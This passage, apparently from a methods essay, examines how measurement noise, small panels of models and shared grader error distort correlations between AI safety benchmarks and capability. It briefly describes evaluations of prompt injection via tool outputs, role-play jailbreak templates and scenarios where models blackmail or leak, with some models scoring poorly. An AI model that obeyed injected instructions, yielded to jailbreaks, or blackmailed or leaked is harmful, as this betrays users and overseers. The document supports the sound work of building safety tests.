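Dividing the observed correlation by √reliability corrects for the effect. For the longer test, this gives 0.40 / √0.32 = 0.71. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. It works poorly when reliability is low.

In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) examine this problem in people's test scores. Psychologists use tasks such as the Stroop and flanker tasks to measure how well someone suppresses an automatic response. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In the flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. Twelve published correlations between scores on the two tasks range from −0.05 to 0.23, which is low for tasks meant to measure the same ability. The tasks may need separate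 abilities, or the scores may be too noisy to show a shared one.

Across 24 such tasks, Rouder and colleagues found that the noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the true differences between people. In a simulation with typical amounts of noise, a true correlation of 0.78 showed up as 0.33. When they applied Spearman's correction to simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% were above 1, the maximum for a correlation. More elaborate statistical models did somewhat better, but even with them the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right for the real tasks.

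Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, treats a corrected correlation above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting it as 1. The errors in the simulations were random, which suggests a more ordinary explanation. If the estimated reliability happens to be too low, the corrected correlation will be too high.

The result also depends on how one estimates reliability. The most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

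alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

For the ten original items, alpha is 0.69, which matches the true reliability. For all forty, alpha is 0.30 when the true reliability is 0.32, and the corrected correlation becomes 0.74. A builder might then think the noise items had made the test slightly more dependent on capability. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, notes that alpha can underestimate reliability when items differ in how strongly they reflect the trait. Pass-fail items add another difficulty. In simulations for *A Comparison of Modern and Popular Approaches to Calculating Reliability*, with ten items per trait and a true correlation of 0.70, the corrected correlation averaged about 0.65 with one method of estimating reliability and was closer to 0.70 with another.

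Moss also gives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in the reliability itself. Suppose a builder has run the forty-item test on 26 models and found a capability correlation of 0.40 and a reliability of 0.32. The corrected correlation of 0.71 has a standard error of 0.30 if we treat the reliability as known exactly, and about 0.36 if we don't. With the larger standard error, the 95% interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The 0.36 is rough because the formula assumes that all items are alike, but the correction clearly can't make up for a very noisy test on a small panel. With a reliability of 0.97, the correction hardly changes the 0.40, and the standard error is 0.17.

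All of this assumes that the noise is unrelated to capability, which may not be true of AI models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that ambiguity in safety judgements of small language models was related to the difficulty of the evaluation and the capability of the model. For HarmBench and AirBench, the ambiguity was partly predictable even on held-out models. The share of unusable answers can also be related to capability. InjecAgent tests whether a tool-using model obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated 0.55 with capability.

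Errors that affect both measures are worse still. If the same software misreads a model's answers on the capability test and the safety test, the misreading will make the two scores move together. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows in its derivation that such shared error adds to the covariance or subtracts from it, so it can raise or lower the correlation. Dividing by √reliability doesn't remove this shared error.

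### Two low correlations in agent-safety tests

Wang and colleagues provide the best AI example of a low correlation that noise can't explain. They ran four safety tests for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024–25 by nine developers. One test was R-Judge, which has 571 records of agents' actions, 301 of them unsafe. Its correlation with capability depends heavily on the scoring method.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
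|---|---|---|
| Specificity (share of harmless records passed) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Recall (share of unsafe records caught) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two above) | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 (the official score) | 0.76 | 0.62 |

To see whether specificity was merely noisy, one can look at its split-half reliability. Wang and colleagues divided the records at random into two halves, gave every model a score on each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. Averaged over 50 splits, this correlation was h = 0.98. A half is a shorter and therefore noisier test than the whole, so they converted the figure to full length with a standard formula:

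reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

This gives 0.99, so correcting for noise leaves the correlation at 0.16. F1 had a reliability of 0.96. Both scores are precise, but their correlations with capability are very different.

Specificity gives reliable scores, but they seem to reflect largely how readily a model calls records unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of the harmless records because it called nearly everything unsafe. Mistral-Nemo passed 80% of them but missed more than half of the unsafe records. GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, passed only 61% of the harmless records but caught about nine in ten unsafe ones. A model that called every record harmless would get a perfect specificity of 1. So noise doesn't explain the low correlation, but the low correlation doesn't make specificity a good safety score.

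(F1 has the opposite weakness. A model that answers "unsafe" every time gets 0.69, which is better than five of the 21 models with valid results.)

Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test shows another way a correlation can come out too low. The test wraps forbidden requests in a template, a standard piece of text meant to get round a model's refusals. With a single template, which asks the model to play a character, 11 of the 22 models refused every request. All 11 got the top score, so the test couldn't rank them against each other. When Wang and colleagues averaged scores over three templates, no model got the top score.

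They compared both versions with AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. To adjust for capability, they ranked the models on each safety test and on a combined MMLU and GPQA score, removed the part of each safety ranking that the capability ranking predicted, and correlated what was left. The adjusted correlation was 0.50 with one template and 0.72 with three.

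Most of the gain probably came from prompts that separate the models, and rather little from averaging out noise. In the three-template data, the role-play template alone gave 0.44, while the other two gave 0.70 and 0.62. One well-chosen template did nearly as well as all three together. A ceiling can still mislead a test builder in the same way as noise, because it hides real differences between models.

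The 0.72 figure also has two problems. AgentHarm counts it as safe when an agent attempts a harmful task and fails, which makes weak models look safer than they are. Two models also had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90, the adjusted correlation would have been 0.46.

### How uncertain a measured correlation is

Even with a perfectly reliable score, the panel is only a sample of models. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation r from n models is to convert it to

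z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). One then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts back. For r = 0.40 and 26 models, z is 0.424 with a standard error of 0.209, and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.68.

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval for an observed 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
| 26 | 0.01 to 0.68 |
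| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 192 | 0.27 to 0.51 |

The panel behind the 40% threshold for a "low" capability correlation had 26 chat models. With so few models, a test that just meets the threshold could have almost no link to capability or a fairly strong one. To be 95% confident that the true correlation is below 0.40, a test builder would have to observe a correlation of about 0.08 or less.

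These intervals are too narrow for real panels because models from one developer share data and training methods, so they aren't fully independent. To account for this, Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models. For the adjusted correlation of 0.72 on 19 models, this gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, compared with about 0.38 to 0.89 from the simple formula.

Small panels of models can show relationships that aren't there. On seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging well and acting safely. On 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

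The fall in specificity's correlation with MMLU, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20, is harder to attribute to chance. The confidence interval for 0.85 is roughly 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes 0.16, so the models added later were probably different in kind. Even a highly reliable score, which ranks every model on one panel precisely, can correlate differently with capability on the next.

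### Telling noise from independence

Suppose three tests, each with forty items, all have a capability correlation of 0.40. The noisy test is the earlier one with ten real items and thirty noise items. In the safety-heavy test, every item has c = 0.16 and s = 0.34. In the format-heavy test, every item has c = 0.16, s = 0.10 and a loading of 0.32 on a trait related to question format. The adjusted item-total correlation leaves out whatever capability predicts.

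| | Noisy | Safety-heavy | Format-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with capability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reliability | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average adjusted item-total correlation | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Correlation with the safety trait | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

A builder can estimate every row except the last, which nobody can observe. Those estimates are enough to identify the noisy test, but not to tell the safety-heavy test from the format-heavy one.

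**Split-half reliability** is the easiest way to check whether noise explains a low correlation, since it needs no new data. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions and recorded how much each model's accuracy changed on each question. Between models, these changes had an average correlation of 0.00 on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Noise could have caused this, because each change was estimated from a limited number of attempts. But when they split each model's attempts in half, the changes in the two halves correlated between 0.60 and 0.87, depending on the model. This implies a reliability of at least 0.75 for the full set of attempts, so a true correlation of 0.50 between two models would have shown up as roughly 0.38 or more. The changes were therefore real but specific to each model. On Humanity's Last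 Exam, a set of very hard questions, the halves correlated as little as 0.23 for one model, so a near-zero correlation between models is much weaker evidence there that their changes are unrelated.

The correction depends on how the test is split. Wang and colleagues' score for avoiding blackmail and leaks had a reliability of only 0.70, and correcting for this would change its correlation with capability from −0.44 to −0.53. However, one half of the test consisted of the blackmail scenarios and the other of the leaking scenarios. A model may do one but not the other, so some of the "noise" may be a real difference in behaviour.

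Desai and colleagues raise a related objection. They mention the Apgar score, a measure of newborn babies' health that combines five signs that needn't be correlated. A safety test could likewise be a checklist of separate dangers. Its split-half reliability might then be low even though every item is worth including, and the noise-corrected correlation would describe a common trait nobody set out to measure.

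**Repeated runs** measure run-to-run noise but not a model's stable quirks. In the noisy test, suppose 80% of the remainders' variance is stable from run to run. Two runs would then correlate 0.86, although the reliability is only 0.32. A builder who used 0.86 in the correction would get a corrected correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.71, and would wrongly conclude that the test was only weakly related to capability.

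*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes this distinction for language models, separating stability when the same prompt is repeated from consistency across different items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs of a personality questionnaire, but warns that this shows only that the same 25 models give stable answers. It doesn't show that the questionnaire's structure would hold for new models. Repeated runs are still useful because they show a test builder whether to average several runs or look for more and better items.

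The adjusted item-total correlation helps find the items responsible. In the noisy test, it is 0.12 for the ten real items and zero for the thirty others. On a panel of 50 models, it is too uncertain to judge single items, but its average over a group of thirty items is much steadier. As the table shows, it can't distinguish safety from a shared format.

Wang and colleagues found that capability-adjusted scores differed a good deal between developers, on both jailbreaks and the blackmail and leak scenarios. Among three models of similar measured capability, o3-mini scored 0.99 on avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Random errors wouldn't produce this pattern across developers. Differences in safety training would, but so would differences in some skill that MMLU and GPQA don't cover.

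**Agreement with an outside safety measure** is the only one of these checks that could distinguish the safety-heavy test from the format-heavy one. Suppose an outside test correlates 0.70 with the safety trait and shares nothing else with the three tests. It would correlate 0.59 with the safety-heavy test, 0.28 with the noisy one and 0.18 with the format-heavy one. If the outside test instead measured the same format trait and no safety, it could correlate 0.56 with the format-heavy test and make that test look like a good measure of safety.

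Desai and colleagues found this danger when they sorted benchmarks only by whether an AI model grades the answers. Sharing this feature predicted the correlation between two benchmarks with a coefficient of 0.526, while the coefficient for sharing a concept was −0.058. They also found that a benchmark's scores for gender bias and racial bias were more alike than two benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias. An outside measure should therefore have a different format and a different grader. Wang and colleagues' two tests of harmful compliance both used graders from OpenAI. To check their result, they replaced the AgentHarm score with each model's refusal rate on the AgentHarm tasks, as judged by a Gemini model. The adjusted correlation with jailbreak safety fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

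Poor agreement with an outside measure is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content often had near-zero or negative correlations with other benchmarks of the same kind. They don't take this as proof of bad construction, because a concept like bias may cover several separate things. If a new test has a reliability of 0.90 and disagrees with an equally reliable outside test, its builder can rule out noise as the cause, but still has to work out from the items which of the two tests measures the kind of safety in question.

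## How much reliability a lower correlation costs

Dropping items usually makes a test less reliable, because a shorter test averages out less noise. But the loss also depends on which items are dropped, and this is the second difference between the three rules. The clearest way to compare them is to run all three on the same pool of items.

### One pool, three rules

Suppose a builder has 200 items of four kinds. Capability and safety are independent, and the builder knows every capability loading exactly.

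| Kind of item | Number | c | s | Sum of c | Sum of s | Sum of remainder variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25 | 5 | 37 |
| Mixed | 50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 15 | 25 | 33 |
| Weak | 60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 9 | 6 | 58 |
| Noise | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Full pool | 200 | | | 49 | 36 | 168 |

In the full pool, capability contributes 49² = 2,401 to the variance of the total score, safety contributes 36² = 1,296, and the remainders contribute 168, which gives a variance of 3,865 and a standard deviation of 62.2. The total therefore correlates 49 / 62.2 = 0.79 with capability and 36 / 62.2 = 0.58 with safety. Its reliability is (2,401 + 1,296) / 3,865 = 0.96.

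A **loading cut-off of 0.20** removes the capability items and the mixed items. The remaining loadings add up to 9 and 6, so the variance is 81 + 36 + 98 = 215 and the standard deviation is 14.7. The correlations are 9 / 14.7 = 0.61 and 6 / 14.7 = 0.41, and the reliability is 117 / 215 = 0.54.

**Retaining 75% of the items** removes the 50 with the highest loadings, which are the capability items. The remaining loadings add up to 24 and 31, and the variance is 576 + 961 + 131 = 1,668. The correlations are 0.59 and 0.76, and the reliability is 0.92.

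To meet a whole-test target of 0.50, the builder first removes the items with the highest ratio of capability loading to item-total correlation. This ratio is initially 1.08 for capability items, 0.78 for weak items, 0.56 for mixed items and 0 for noise items. With the capability items gone, the total still correlates 0.59 with capability, so the builder starts removing the weak items. The test meets the target when two weak items are left. Removing those two as well, to keep the sums simple, leaves 90 items whose total score has a variance of 225 + 625 + 73 = 923.

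| Test | Items | Capability correlation | Correlation with safety | Reliability | Noise-corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 200 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Cut-off at 0.20 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Lowest 75% | 150 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Target of 0.50 | 90 | 0.494 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Mixed items alone | 50 | 0.505 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The cut-off lowers the capability correlation from 0.79 to 0.61, but only because it makes the scores noisier. What the remaining items measure in common correlates slightly more strongly with capability than before. The loss of reliability is also large enough to affect comparisons between models. If the builder wrote a second test with the same mix of items, and scores were normally distributed, two randomly chosen models would come out in the same order on both tests 68% of the time, compared with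 91% for the full pool.

The comparison puts the cut-off at a disadvantage, because the result depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 0.30 would keep the mixed items and produce the same test as the 75% rule. Keeping the lowest half of the items instead of the lowest 75% would produce the same test as the cut-off. Both rules carry the same risk, because they rank the mixed items second worst, although these are by far the best measures of safety in the pool.

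The whole-test target keeps the mixed items but leads to a different mistake. It accepts the 90-item test, which is the 50 mixed items plus 40 noise items, and rejects the 50 mixed items alone, although the shorter test is more reliable and measures safety better. On a panel of 50 models, the standard error of these correlations is about 0.11, ten times the 0.011 gap that determines which test passes.

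Removing the noise items therefore makes the test shorter and more reliable. *Determination of the Optimum Number of Items to Retain in a Test* (Bedell, 1950) works out which items to discard for this purpose, and points out that a tester can get more reliable scores from already marked scripts by ignoring the inefficient items.

A builder who removes the noise items first still has to be careful with the other rules. If the target stays at 0.50, the builder must discard 17 of the 50 mixed items to lower the correlation from 0.505 to 0.500. If the rule is to keep 75% of the items, applying it to the 160 that remain lets ten capability items back in, because noise items no longer fill those places. The capability correlation is then 0.65 instead of 0.59.

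### Making the test longer again

The obvious remedy for low reliability is to write more items. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much this helps. If a test has reliability ρ and becomes n times as long with items of the same kind, then

new reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

It follows from the way the variances of items add up, and with n = 2 it becomes the earlier formula for split-half reliability.

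To find the length for a desired reliability ρ′, one solves for n:

n = ρ′(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − ρ′))

The cut-off test has a reliability (ρ) of 0.544. To reach 0.90, it would have to be n = (0.90 × 0.456) / (0.544 × 0.10) = 7.54 times as long, or about 754 items.

| Length of the cut-off test | Reliability | Capability correlation | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
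| 200 items | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 400 items | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 754 items | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| No limit on length | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

At 754 items, the capability correlation is back at 0.79, the same as in the original pool. The test is now nearly four times as long as that pool, less reliable, and slightly worse at measuring safety. If the builder added only weak items and left out the noise, 268 would be enough for a reliability of 0.90, but the correlations would be the same.

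The formula works for repeated runs as well as for items. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies it to four small language models that answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions repeatedly. Two runs per question were enough for a reliability of 0.80, and three for 0.90. These figures measure reliability across runs of the same questions, so a builder can't use them to work out how many questions a test needs.

### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

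The full pool has a reliability of 0.96 and measures mostly capability. Splitting the variance of each total score into its sources shows this. In the model with independent traits, each trait's share of the variance is the square of its correlation with the total, and the two shares add up to the reliability.

| Test | Share from capability | Share from safety | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
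| Full pool | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Cut-off at 0.20 | 38% | 17% | 46% |
| Lowest 75% | 35% | 58% | 8% |
| Target of 0.50 | 24% | 68% | 8% |
| Mixed items alone | 25% | 71% | 4% |

Psychologists have two coefficients for this distinction. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues, in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable*, set out both. They use a bifactor model, with a general factor behind every item and group factors behind some, all unrelated to each other. Then

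omega = share of the total's variance from all shared factors

omega hierarchical = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² / variance of the total

Omega corresponds to reliability as defined here. Omega hierarchical is never larger than omega, and the two are equal only if there are no group factors, which are factors shared by only some of the items. If omega is high and omega hierarchical is low, much of the variance in total scores comes from group factors. Zinbarg and colleagues advise reporting two or more subscores in that case, because if the total correlated with something else, nobody could tell which part of the test was responsible.

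Cronbach's alpha can be the same for tests with such differences. In *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb*, Revelle and Zinbarg compare three artificial six-item tests that all have an alpha of 0.53. One has an estimated omega of 0.89 and an omega hierarchical of about 0.05. Another has an estimated omega of 0.67 and an omega hierarchical of zero. The third has an estimated omega of 0.56 and an omega hierarchical of 0.53, and it is the only one whose items all measure the same thing.

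The ideal coefficient for a safety test would be omega hierarchical with safety as the general factor, which is the "share from safety" in the table. Ordinary software can't calculate it, because the general factor the software finds may not be safety. In the full pool, the strongest single factor correlates about 0.78 with capability and 0.63 with safety. A test builder who mistook this factor for safety would attribute 95% of the variance in total scores to safety, when the true figure is 34%. After running simulations, Zinbarg and colleagues rejected both this shortcut and alpha as estimates of omega hierarchical.

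A builder with outside capability scores can do better by subtracting capability's share of the variance, which is the squared capability correlation, from omega. The remainder is the share of the variance that the items have in common apart from capability. It is 0.96 − 0.62 = 0.34 for the full pool and 0.54 − 0.38 = 0.17 for the cut-off test (subtracted before rounding). If the traits are independent, safety can account for at most this much, and it may account for less because the remainder would also include the effect of a shared question format.

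A test can be very reliable without showing how a model behaves. The questionnaire scales in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* had split-half reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.99. These barely changed on fresh runs not used to choose the items, so item selection hadn't inflated them. The scales measured very consistently how models describe themselves, but those descriptions didn't match the models' behaviour well.

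### Errors that all items share

Spearman–Brown assumes that each new item brings its own independent errors. If the same error affects every item, a longer test preserves it.

The grader is a likely source of error shared by all the items, since one AI model often marks every answer in a safety test. Suppose the grader gives some models slightly higher scores than another grader would, and every mixed item has a loading of 0.20 on this bias. A split-half check on the 50 mixed items would give a reliability of 0.97, because both halves share the grader. But only 87% of the variance in total scores would recur with a different grader, and adding items could not raise that figure above 89%.

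Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit on real data. He collected 350,000 judgments of answers to general chat prompts, mostly from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). Nine AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. With V for a variance, the reliability of a test with a single judge approaches, as the number of items grows,

V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(systems × judges))

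V(systems) is the variance of the systems' true scores, and V(systems × judges) is the variance from judges favouring different systems. The number of items doesn't appear in the formula.

| Items from | Highest possible reliability with one judge, all nine judges considered | Same, six current judges considered |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 |
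| Anand's screened items | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so the right-hand column is closer to what a careful builder would face. Better grading instructions also helped. Using MT-Bench's own scoring template and reference answers raised the limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched material. In that set-up, two judges and 30 items were as reliable as one judge and 77 items.

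When judges chose the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the limit rose to 0.99, which is almost no limit, although this came from only 11 systems. The order of the answers biased the comparisons, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand didn't study safety benchmarks, and pass-fail marks for refusals could have a higher or lower limit than scores out of five.

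The models under test can also introduce a shared error. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that how consistently models answered the items of psychological tests depended almost entirely on how well a test's design separated the trait from response habits, such as a preference for one answer option. Models looked more consistent than people when the separation was poor, but when it was good, their consistency fell to about zero, while people's declined only somewhat. A safety test on which the safe answer is nearly always a refusal has a similar weakness, because a habit of refusing everything would look like a very reliable trait.

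None of the three rules can remove such errors, because the rules only determine which items are kept and every item has the same problem. To remove them, the builder has to change the grader, the answer format or the balance of safe and unsafe requests.

### Rules with two conditions

If adding noise can lower a test's correlation, a builder can respond by adding a second condition that noise makes harder to meet. Item indices that require some signal do this for single items. For the whole test, a builder could require a reliability of at least 0.90 and a noise-corrected correlation of at most 0.55.

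The full invented pool and the 75% test fail the second condition, and the cut-off test fails both. The 90-item test and the 50 mixed items pass both. The builder can then choose the most reliable passing test, which is the 50 mixed items. Padding the test with noise items no longer helps, because it only lowers reliability.

In questionnaire research, *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) defines discriminant validity by the correlation between two measures after correction for measurement error. It classifies problems by the upper end of that correlation's 95% confidence interval: none below 0.8, marginal from 0.8 to 0.9, moderate from 0.9 to 1, and severe at 1 or above.

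Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025), in *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, call fixed limits below 1 arbitrary and propose two steps. First, the noise-corrected correlation between the two traits must be clearly below 1. Second, it must be below the square root of each scale's reliability, so that each scale correlates more strongly with its own trait than the two traits correlate with each other.

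The table shows the results of applying both proposals to the invented tests with a panel of 50 models. The calculations assume that the reliabilities are known and the capability score is exact.

| Test | Noise-corrected correlation | Upper end of the interval | Square root of reliability | Rönkkö and Cho | Pieters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.98 | Marginal problem | Passes |
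| Cut-off at 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.74 | Severe problem | Fails |
| Lowest 75% | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.96 | No problem | Passes |
| Target of 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.96 | No problem | Passes |
| Mixed items alone | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.98 | No problem | Passes |

Both proposals flag the cut-off test, even though its raw correlation of 0.61 looked like an improvement. With 50 models, its builder couldn't rule out that everything the items share is capability. But both proposals are too lenient to guard against safetywashing, since the full pool passes one and has only a marginal problem on the other. They check whether two scales measure different things at all, and a safety test can do that while still rewarding developers mainly for capability. A builder would need to set a lower ceiling and defend it as a judgement.

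Rönkkö and Cho also warn against applying any limit mechanically. Suppose one thermometer reads only temperatures above freezing, another reads only those below, and each shows zero outside its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings have a correlation of only about 0.45 in absolute value. For the same reason, a safety test that separates only weak models could have a low correlation with a capability test that separates only strong ones, even if both measure capability.

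An older method uses both conditions to select items. *Maximizing the discriminating power of a multiple-score test* (Loevinger, Gleser and DuBois, 1953) describes how to build a test with several subscores, each made of items that belong together and each as unrelated to the others as possible. It measures how well items belong together by saturation, the share of a score's variance that comes from covariances between items. The procedure starts a subtest with three items that covary strongly. It then repeatedly discards every item that would lower the saturation and adds the one that raises it most, until no items are left to consider. Further formulas then identify items to remove so that the subtests correlate less with each other.

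The invented pool shows why both parts are necessary. Two mixed items have a covariance of 0.34, the highest of any pair, so the subtest begins with three of them. The procedure immediately drops the weak and noise items, which would lower the saturation, and then adds the other mixed items one by one. After that, it adds all 50 capability items, because they share capability with the mixed items and so still raise the saturation. The resulting test has a reliability of 0.97 and a capability correlation of 0.79, no better than the full pool. If the builder then treats the capability score as the other subtest and removes items to lower the correlation with it, this step removes the capability items and leaves the 50 mixed items.

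A stepwise procedure can get stuck when there are more than two conditions, and test makers have turned to search algorithms. Dörendahl and Greiff (2020) describe one called ant colony optimization, which compares many candidate scales on several criteria at once, such as reliability and correlations with outside measures. Olaru and Danner used it in *Developing cross-cultural short scales using ant colony optimization* to choose a 15-item personality questionnaire, based on answers from 5,567 people in five countries. Their criteria included reliability, coverage of the subject and prediction of outside outcomes. Someone building a safety test could add the correlation with capability to these criteria. But a more powerful search also finds more chance patterns in a small panel of models, so checking the result on new models would matter even more.

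### The case for keeping every item

All these methods assume that a good test's items measure the same trait, but a safety test may cover several separate dangers. Suppose the 60 weak items in the invented pool are the only ones about chemical and biological weapons. The 50 mixed items have better figures in every column, but they provide no information about weapons. The weak items may be the best available evidence on that danger, even though they barely reflect the trait that the mixed items measure.

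Psychologists have run into this conflict. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* argues that common ways of choosing items favour reliability at the expense of validity, which is harder to quantify. It compares 75-item health knowledge tests whose items were chosen either for how strongly they reflect a common factor or for how well they cover the subject, and it looks for a compromise between the two. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* found that one conventional selection method produced short scales with high reliability but poor validity.

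Safety benchmarks probably lose more than most tests when items that fit badly with the others are cut. Desai and colleagues fitted pairs of benchmarks with either one trait or two. The second trait improved predictions by an average of 0.032 when both benchmarks covered the same safety concept, compared with 0.012 when both covered the same capability concept. They add that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting, so an item that fits badly may be measuring a different danger.

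The builder can instead keep all 200 items, publish the capability correlation next to the score, and perhaps adjust the score by subtracting the part of each model's total that its capability score predicts. In the invented pool, this adjustment leaves a variance of 36² + 168 = 1,464, and the adjusted score correlates 36 / 38.3 = 0.94 with safety, which is higher than for any of the pruned tests. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.96 instead of 1, the correlation is still 0.91.

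The argument is strong, but it assumes that capability and safety are independent. If they correlate at 0.5, and c and s now stand for each trait's direct effect on an item, the adjustment also subtracts the part of safety that correlates with capability. The adjusted total of all 200 items then correlates at 0.80 with safety, compared with 0.81 for the unadjusted total. The unadjusted total of the 50 mixed items correlates at 0.92 with safety.

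Adjusted scores are also harder to use. They change whenever the builder adds models to the panel, because the predicted part changes, and a developer could improve one by making a model do worse on the capability benchmarks. Publishing the plain score, the adjusted score and separate scores for each danger would preserve the most information, but only readers who look beyond the headline number would benefit.

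### How far the example depends on its numbers

The invented pool isn't obviously unrealistic. If a single trait were fitted to it, the standard deviation of its items' discrimination would be about 0.7 times the mean, well inside the range that Spagliardi and colleagues found for real safety benchmarks. Items that carry little signal are also common in practice. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming research, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. But Spagliardi and colleagues fitted only one trait to each benchmark, so their results can't show how often a good safety item also has a high capability loading.

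The ranking of the three rules depends on that. If the mixed items had c = 0.15 instead of 0.30, a cut-off of 0.20 would keep them and remove only the capability items. The resulting test would have a correlation of 0.45 with capability, a correlation of 0.84 with safety, and a reliability of 0.90. A whole-test target of 0.50 would do slightly worse, because the builder would stop with five capability items still in the test. That test would have a correlation of 0.82 with safety.

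If noise items have lowered the test's correlation with capability, adding more items in the same mix raises the correlation again, whatever the loadings.
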